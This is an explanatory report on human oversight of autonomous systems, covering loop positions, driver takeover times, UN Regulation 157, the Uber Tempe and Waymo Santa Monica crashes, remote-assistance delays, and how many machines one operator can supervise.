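# Human oversight of autonomous systems that act faster than people can intervene, and the case for automating oversight

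## What oversight means and where a person can stand in it

Human oversight of a machine means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems, and developers often cite it to reassure people about their products. But some autonomous systems must act before a person could notice a problem, understand it and respond. Self-driving cars are the familiar example, and there are others in weapons, cyber defence, power grids and financial markets. Engineers already use other machines to do part of the supervision of such systems. People disagree about how much more of it machines can do and which parts humans must keep.

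On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and quickly crossed the road through the gap in front of that car. The Waymo car braked, struck her and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car had slowed to under 6 mph at contact and that, according to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo has an interest in both figures, and the board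 had not determined a probable cause when it published.

At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet each second, and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it takes roughly 0.7 seconds to slow to 6 mph. A human overseer could have done little in that time. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, recorded that no safety operator was in the vehicle. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the curb. Remote assistance agents answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path while it keeps driving itself, so their job does not include braking for a child. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. Someone at Waymo could have done more weeks earlier by limiting its cars to 10 mph beside any school at drop-off time, which would have lowered the speed at which this one hit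 the girl.

### Positions a person can take

A machine of this kind runs a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In the car, sensors register a shape beside a stopped vehicle, software identifies a person and selects hard braking, and the brakes slow the wheels. The sensors then measure the result and the cycle starts again. A person can take part in any step by watching the camera picture, approving or refusing the decision, or pressing the pedal. If the machine has to wait for the person at any step, the whole cycle can go no faster than the person responds.

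The cycle is the "loop" in the phrase "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace what may be one of the earliest drawings of it to work by Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the moving parts. They distinguish this control loop from an information loop, in which a person is only told what is going on, as when a friend keeps someone "in the loop". They object that companies use the phrase to suggest that a person is in the control loop when that person is at most in the information loop. They also think the metaphor is wrong for software that scores or sorts people, because its decisions do not return to the place the data came from. The metaphor fits a car better, because a car does have a return path, but describing a person as "in the loop" still doesn't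 establish that they can reach the brake.

The usual scheme distinguishes four positions for a person: in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop and above the loop. Writers also call the last "over the loop" or "in command".

| Position | The person's part | In a car | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system may not act until a person approves the action | The car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm | Slow, and approval becomes a reflex when requests pile up |
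| On the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it | The driver watches the road while the car steers | Attention fades |
| Out of the loop | Nobody can intervene while the system runs | A controller times each injection of fuel | Nobody can correct in the moment what the designers missed |
| Above the loop (high-level oversight) | People set goals, limits and permissions beforehand and review results afterwards, without judging single actions | The operator chooses the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive | Harm to an individual comes to light late |

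One system can have people in several of these places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weaknesses of standing in, on and over the loop. It recommends layering the three according to the stakes, so that a person approves individual actions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, define these differences more precisely using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the program is the automated system and the oracle is the human. A query counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and an emergency stop does not count as an output. A person who can only stop the process therefore never receives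 a real query, and Chiodo and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring". The human performs an "endpoint action" if the program makes one real query at the very end and returns the answer as its result, as when a driver chooses among routes offered by a navigation program. In "involved interaction", the program can make any number of real queries along the way. Chiodo and colleagues expect this arrangement to be the safest because the human has more chances to catch a mistake.

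"Trivial" here describes only the computation. For a factory robot or a car, a stop that works may be the most valuable thing an overseer has, and Chiodo and colleagues allow that it can be a crucial safety role. The larger limitation for fast systems is that the oracle is defined as replying instantly, while a real human takes time to answer each question.

A human's presence also doesn't reliably improve the result. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses on decision tasks, and also where the AI alone outperformed the human. These findings concern overall performance, though, and an overseer may be worth having for catching one rare disaster.

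### Control and oversight

So far, this report has used "oversight" for everything a supervising person might do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this "supervision" and divide it into control and oversight. Control takes place before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Examples include a speed limit in the car's software and a driver pressing the brake. Oversight takes place afterwards or through policy and governance. It uses audits, accident reports, liability and appeals to detect failures, repair them where possible and give people reasons to prevent the next one.

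The line between oversight and control is not perfectly clear. Manheim and Homewood call it "active oversight" when a person watches in real time and steps in if something looks wrong. But stepping in is control, and they accept that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs control. The distinction also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector at the end of a production line can be seen as overseeing the machines, or as the human in the loop of a larger system that includes both inspector and machines. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management but want the method, and the risk it addresses, recorded.

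Confusing the two can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A company that logs every decision its system makes and reviews the logs on Fridays has oversight. If a regulation requires "human oversight" and everyone takes the phrase to mean prevention, the company appears to have a protection that it lacks. Manheim and Homewood have this worry about the AI Act and the main American and OECD guidance, which leave the terms vague. The gap may do little harm in banking, because a bank that discovers a fraud in time can reverse the payment, but nobody can reverse a collision.

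A machine can be under control even when it acts too fast for a person to supervise, so it is a mistake to think that control always needs a person watching. Engineers control fuel injection, for example, by fixing its limits in advance. This works when they know the system well and can specify the situations it will meet, but it can fail when the system's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone aboard can take over if rain blocks the sensors. The plan fails when the passengers are children. A car designed to pull over and wait for instructions has a similar problem if it is used to deliver parcels, because nobody is inside to notice that it has stopped.

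### What an effective overseer needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, warns that approval becomes largely formal when the reviewer lacks evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by way of moral responsibility. Their overseer must have the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, command of their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. In practical terms an overseer needs:

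- information about what the machine is doing and what is happening around it;
- enough understanding to tell a dangerous action from an unusual one, and to know which intervention would help;
- authority to intervene, without having to ask someone else first;
- a means of intervention that works, since a broken stop button, in the example Sterz and colleagues use, offers only the appearance of a choice;
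- time to use all of these.

The list assumes a person who is alert and willing. Sterz and colleagues point out that watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and they no longer consider that overseer effective. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. They would add that someone must be able to trace responsibility back to a person.

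Time is the condition to watch in the cases ahead, because the others fail without enough of it. Sterz and colleagues do not list it separately, but they say time pressure reduces an overseer's knowledge first and then their power. An overseer with a few seconds may not understand a warning, and one with a split second may not reach the stop button. They do count hitting the button milliseconds before a robot injures someone as a real decision, but the person who does so has already seen the danger and has a hand near the button.

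Whether a person can intervene in time depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment when intervening can still prevent harm. When this is shorter than the time a person needs to understand and react, Manheim and Homewood call it a speed mismatch. They also suggest a rough score for any supervision scheme, found by multiplying the share of risks it covers, the share of failures it detects and the share it remedies. A scheme that covers 90 per cent, detects 80 per cent and remedies half scores 0.36. If the person always acts too late to prevent an irreversible harm, the share remedied is zero, so the score is zero however good the person's information and training are.

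### Driving automation at levels 2, 3 and 4

Car makers describe the driver's role with a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, the driver is on the loop. The car steers and controls its speed at the same time, for instance in a motorway traffic jam, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control at any moment, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

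At level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within limits such as certain roads, speeds or weather. The driver does not have to watch the road but must respond to a "request to intervene", which SAE International's *Automated Driving* defines as a notice to begin or resume driving promptly. The time a person needs to take over is called the takeover time, and the car has to stay safe until then. At level 4, no driver has to take over. The system manages its own failures and brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Waymo describes its system as level 4, with restrictions on where and when it may operate.

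The main division in SAE's levels of driving automation is between levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for level 3 and above, and makes avoiding a crash part of that system's work. Noticing a child is still the driver's job at level 2, but at level 4 the machine handles the time-critical part of driving.

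### The case for automating oversight

Designers of fast systems often put the decision at the edge, meaning on the device that acts, such as a car or drone, rather than in a distant data centre. A smoke alarm that sounds its own siren decides at the edge. A swarm is a group of many machines whose joint behaviour arises from local rules and messages, with no central controller. Motorway traffic is a little like a swarm, since each driver reacts to the car ahead and a wave of braking travels backwards for miles without anyone ordering it. In federated decision making, separate units or organisations decide locally and share only part of their information or learning. A phone keyboard, for example, chooses its own suggestions and sends its maker a summary of what it has learned but not the user's messages. The operating envelope is the set of conditions and actions within which a system may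 act without asking. A lift, for example, travels between floors on its own but stays put when overloaded.

In all of these the person steps back from individual actions, and some writers conclude that supervision has to change as well. Bill Franks made an early version of this argument in *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (Kennesaw State University, 2021). He argued that human approval works for a manageable number of decisions in a reasonable time, as when a doctor confirms a suspected cancer before surgery, but cannot work for a car that must constantly choose whether to accelerate, brake or turn, or for a country defending itself against a swarm of armed drones. He wanted people to monitor the overall process and hold a kill switch.

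In *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Emre Kazim argues that automated decisions are too numerous and too fast for people to approve case by case, so oversight must itself be automated. He proposes that one AI system monitor another and stay independent of it, while people define the rules and thresholds and serious matters go to a human. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, an AI governance company, and his article gives no measurements to support its figures.

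The thesis combines two problems, volume and speed, that have different remedies. More staff could handle the volume, at least in principle. Kazim mentions fraud models that check millions of transactions an hour. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, checking one million an hour would take about 8,300 reviewers working around the clock. That would be extremely expensive, but a bank could review a sample or only the suspicious cases. The reviewers would also lose concentration. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which machines outpace the people checking them "oversight saturation", and warns that scrutiny can weaken long before any visible failure. Speed is harder to address because adding people does not shorten the time it takes to react, so more people in Michigan could not have braked the car in Santa Monica any sooner.

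When a machine acts too fast for human approval, its owner could slow it down, narrow the range of conditions it operates in, or decline to deploy it, rather than run it under an automatic supervisor. Manheim and Homewood stress that for some systems no adequate supervision may exist. Designers can also automate only part of the oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes supplementing human review with limits on what a system may do without approval and automatic checks of whatever needs no judgement. It argues that overseeing a capable machine erodes the skills an overseer needs, so designers should save human attention for decisions that require it.

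Two objections are more fundamental. The first is that automated oversight is circular. If people distrust an AI system enough to want a supervisor for it, a second AI system acting as that supervisor seems to need one too. Kazim acknowledges the comparison with police who govern themselves but argues that it holds only when the supervision is opaque and the system monitors itself. The second objection is that a person with only high-level control, who sets general limits in advance and reads summaries afterwards, may be called an overseer without deciding anything that matters in any particular case.

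## How long one human intervention takes

A person can prevent harm only if everything they have to do fits into the time budget. Written out:

detection + link delay out + understanding + decision + link delay back + execution ≤ time budget

Detection runs from the first detectable sign of a hazard until the person notices it. The link delays are the time it takes for a signal to reach a remote person and for their answer to return, and both are zero for a driver in the car. Execution runs from the person's decision until the machine responds, which includes the time a driver takes to move a foot to the pedal. The sum excludes braking time because the budget already ends at the last moment when braking would still work. The steps can overlap a little, since a driver may lift a foot before deciding what to do.

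Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h or 67 mph) towards a stopped lorry that first becomes visible at 150 metres. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or about 64 metres. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds. The car travels 45 metres during each 1.5 seconds of delay. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds stops about 5 metres short of the lorry. One who brakes after 3 seconds hits it at 28 km/h, and one who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at 79 km/h.

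### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from an alert, or from the first sign of trouble if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The mean takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, barely enough to save the car in the example.

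Much of that range comes from how urgently drivers had to act. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to rush. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people take more time when they have it, checking mirrors or adjusting their seat before they take the wheel. A driver with a long takeover time may therefore have been able to take over faster.

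The figure of 2.72 seconds may also be too optimistic. Some participants never responded, and the studies left them out of their means. Most experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Nearly all the studies used simulators, which could bias the results either way, since a driver who knows the danger is unreal may not hurry. Most importantly, crashes depend on the slowest responses, and conditions with slower average takeover times also had more variation between drivers (the correlation between mean and spread was 0.82). Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show what time budget would be safe, because an accident may involve a rare case, such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

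Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper until it signalled them to take over. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, at a simulated 70 mph. At that speed, the fastest driver covered about 60 metres before taking control and the slowest about 800. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) says designers should plan for the range of times, not just the average.

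Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than average. They also cite an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, so takeover time depends heavily on the setting. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) notes that two people doing the same thing when the alert comes may need different amounts of time to take over. Differences in mental ability could be one reason. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the main predictor of whether a driver took over without a collision, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. But drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulse, were more likely to crash.

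### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Liang and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel, though a driver can be in that position and still not know what is happening. The time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex. Others, including Liang and colleagues, say manual driving starts with the first conscious input, which they usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent.

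Even the stricter definition measures only movement. A startled driver can turn the wheel two degrees without having seen the lorry, and Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A fast reaction may even be a sign that the driver acted without understanding the situation, so takeover time is best read as a minimum for the left side of the inequality.

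Drivers take longer to understand a situation than to take over the controls. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some of the research that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers given this long still had a poor grasp of the situation. Other studies recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers in those studies took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and that the recommended times left an average buffer of 6 seconds after that. In one experiment, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions down to the target rate.

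At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 260 metres in the 2.65 and 6 seconds combined. If the car issued its request even earlier, a driver who saw nothing wrong might take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a time budget that adapts to the driver and the situation. The car would then have to predict how long its driver will need, and there is still little evidence for several of the signals it might use, such as heart rate.

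### The ten-second handover in UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. The original 2020 version capped their speed at 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h. When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand.

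The car must keep driving throughout those 10 seconds. It may slow down, and it must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If a collision becomes imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. When the 10 seconds run out, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may start this manoeuvre immediately if the car or the system has a severe fault.

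At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. A car can give the driver 10 seconds' warning of heavy rain or the end of a motorway, but not of a tyre falling off a lorry. The regulation therefore assigns sudden hazards to the car and leaves the driver to handle those that can wait. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed more than 20 seconds to take over, so the car must also be able to stop safely by itself.

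### Why watching fails

In a level 3 car, the driver mostly relies on an alert to detect a problem. At level 2, and in many test vehicles, the person has to notice the hazard unaided, often after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. People are bad at this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer that moved around a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

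Lisanne Bainbridge, also a psychologist, built on such findings in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control a process lose the skill of controlling it and their feel for how it behaves. When they do have to step in, something unusual has already happened, and handling it takes more skill than routine control did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, in which operators seldom have to intervene, may require the most investment in training them.

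Her argument undermines a safety case that counts on a human as a dependable backup, but it doesn't show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. A car that rarely needs help could be safer than an ordinary one even if its driver has become a poor substitute. People can also keep their skills with practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

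People who are paying attention may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Straits Times cites drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. This bias increases the understanding and decision times in the inequality, because the person sees the hazard but assumes that the machine is dealing with it.

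In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars put drivers on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The drivers knew they had to supervise it. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not respond to. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

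The share might be lower on a public road, since people on a test track may assume nobody would let them get hurt. Most of the drivers avoided the object, but a camera that checks whether drivers are looking ahead would have passed all 21.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator.

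| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown object that the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle but does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
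| 1.5 | The object is unknown again and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is coming and begins a one-second pause before acting |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |
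| 0.7 after | The operator brakes |

Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over, but the alert came only at the end. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also erased the record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

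At 44 mph, with the brakes slowing the car by 7 metres per second squared, braking had to start about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. That left about 4.2 seconds after the first radar detection to start braking. This is longer than the average takeover time, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, had been looking down towards a phone for most of those seconds. By the time the software identified the danger, it was too late to stop the car, but braking hard at that moment would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph.

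The board named the operator's inattention in its finding of probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The company was relying on sustained attention to a road where little happened, the kind of watching that Mackworth's observers found so hard.

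### Remote people

A remote overseer has the same human limits as a driver, plus a delay in the link to the vehicle. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long signals take to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from his office, gives their answers. Five companies provided figures, though Zoox provided only a worst case. The distances below show how far a car moving at 30 metres per second travels during each delay.

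| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 3–4 m, at worst 15 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 7.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | 9 m, then 2.4 m |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | At worst 10 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure | – |

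A vehicle therefore travels between 6 and 15 metres during a typical signal's round trip. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

The person giving advice takes far longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. In its letter to the senator, Waymo compares its delays to the blink of an eye, which is fair for the signal alone. But it also says that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a car requests it. A car at motorway speed would travel 90 metres in three seconds. The car has often resolved the problem before the advice arrives.

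The companies don't claim that remote assistance can prevent a sudden crash. Waymo states in its letter that its requests for help aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance, and Zoox says in its letter that its staff need not respond in time to avoid a collision. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that a driverless truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, but only when it is stopped or nearly stopped, and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds.

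Markey's office reasonably replies that a car may need advice because it can't find a safe way out by itself. If it has stopped in a dangerous place, a slow answer prolongs the danger. A wrong answer is a separate problem. For example, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it bad information. Neither case requires the person to prevent a collision that is a second away.

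In the Santa Monica crash, the NTSB reports no action by the agent in Michigan until after the impact. If someone there had been watching the live video with a finger on a brake button, the command would have taken about one second to reach the brakes. This assumes Waymo's domestic delay of 150 milliseconds each way and a reaction as fast as the quickest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. At 17 mph, the car would have covered 7.6 metres in that time. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes only about 3.6 metres of hard braking, so if the car's own braking began that far from the girl, the remote command would have come after the car hit her, even with no link delay.

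Someone who knew the street might have begun reacting earlier, though. A queue of five cars outside a school at drop-off time is a warning sign long before a child appears between them, and a person who responds to the queue has several seconds to slow the car.

### What better alerts and training can buy

Better alerts and training make people faster. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 42 metres in that time. Having taken over once before saved 1.00 second, or 30 metres at the same speed. Drivers not holding a phone or other device were 1.33 seconds faster than those who were, and being able to anticipate the request saved about half a second.

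These savings can't simply be added together. The figures for sound and vibration alerts each come from five or fewer studies, and in a statistical model using the whole collection of studies, a sound alert saves only about half a second. The benefit of practice was measured in drivers who repeated a takeover during the same experiment, so it may fade in someone who has to intervene once a year. Training also can't easily reproduce the surprise of a real failure, which is part of what makes a real failure hard to handle.

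Saving a second matters most when the time available is slightly too short. In the lorry example, a driver who responds after 3 seconds instead of 4 crashes at 28 km/h instead of 79, and one who responds after 2.5 seconds instead of 3.5 stops in time. When the car knows about roadworks a kilometre ahead, an ordinary alert leaves enough time. When a child steps out a few metres away, no alert can help, because the time available is shorter than the fastest human response.

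Zhang and colleagues would prefer engineers to give drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or radio warnings between cars, rather than invent new kinds of alert. Driving more slowly also gives drivers more time and needs no new technology. If the lorry is visible at 150 metres, slowing from 30 to 20 metres per second raises the time budget from 2.9 to 6.1 seconds.

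## How many machines one person can attend to

A driver supervises one car. A company with thousands of driverless cars would save little by employing a remote supervisor for each, so each supervisor has to cover several cars. A car may then need help when every supervisor is busy, and the wait adds to the time the intervention takes.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work it out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is:

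fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While it runs, the operator can help five other robots for 2 minutes each, so the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots.

An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is 1. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood contrast it with a factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for days or months. Most machines fall between the two. A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by making it move more slowly, which may mean it gets less done.

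The formula also tends to overestimate how many robots one person can manage. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. In actual use, people stepped in much earlier, either because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or because they distrusted it and gave it only short tasks. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out which one needs help next and remember what it was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can run alone from the time its operator thinks it can. The further apart these are, the fewer robots the operator manages in practice. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number.

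Estimates of how many military machines one person can supervise vary with how much the machines do for themselves. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed experiments in which one person supervised several vehicles. Operators could handle up to 12 cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves, but only about five combat drones on a more demanding mission. Operators can also appear to keep up with more machines by checking each one less. One team tested operators with four, six and eight drones that proposed plans for approval, and settled on four. The drones' proposals were usually correct, so operators got used to accepting them and approved more attacks on things that were not targets.

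### When machines have to wait

The basic formula assumes that help begins as soon as a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each delivery robot waits an average of 3 minutes before the operator turns to it, the fan-out falls from 6 to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

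A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To compare these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Dealing with a drone took 82 seconds on average. A drone in the queue waited 35 seconds, but one whose problem had gone unnoticed waited 264 seconds. Including waiting time reduced the number of drones they predicted one person could manage by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software the operator used.

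The smallest fall came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even then, operators overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones already in trouble.

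The percentages are rough because only three people tested each version. But the long delays when problems went unnoticed fit Mackworth's findings on people watching for rare events. A machine that alerts its operator can avoid much of this delay, provided it detects that it needs help.

Calls can still arrive together, even when an operator is idle for most of the day. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would keep a shared operator busy for between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. This is well below the 70 per cent at which operators start to perform much worse, according to research cited by Cummings and Mitchell. But the estimate is based on measurements of a single robot, and the paper warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

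### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo relies on its cars to call for help. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes the process:

1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed safely without advice.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question. Until then, nobody has been watching the car.
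3. Meanwhile, the car keeps trying to resolve the problem by itself.
4. The agent reviews the situation, then answers a question or suggests a path. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean.
5. The car checks the advice against current conditions and may follow, delay or reject it. In one example, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
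6. The agent returns to a common pool and waits for a request from any car.

A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. If one of the company's four centres fails, the others take over its work.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that the company has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although some of those cars will be parked or charging. The ratio would be impossible if agents had to watch the road for every car, as a safety driver does.

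According to Senator Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned declined to disclose how often their vehicles need help, but Waymo's figures imply a rough upper limit. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause can give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so the agents can't be answering more than about one request every three miles, and the true rate may be far lower.

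Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is little guide to how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them unaided. This is a fair reason not to count every request as a rescue. But Waymo could publish the number of requests that agents answer, or the share in which an agent changes the car's plan, and it keeps these confidential too. Even with those figures, we couldn't tell whether Waymo has enough staff, because many cars may need help at once during a few hours, and an average wouldn't show this.

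### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and take turns crossing, so they should not have needed help.

But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's own account of the day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests backed up, so some cars waited longer than usual for an answer and added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

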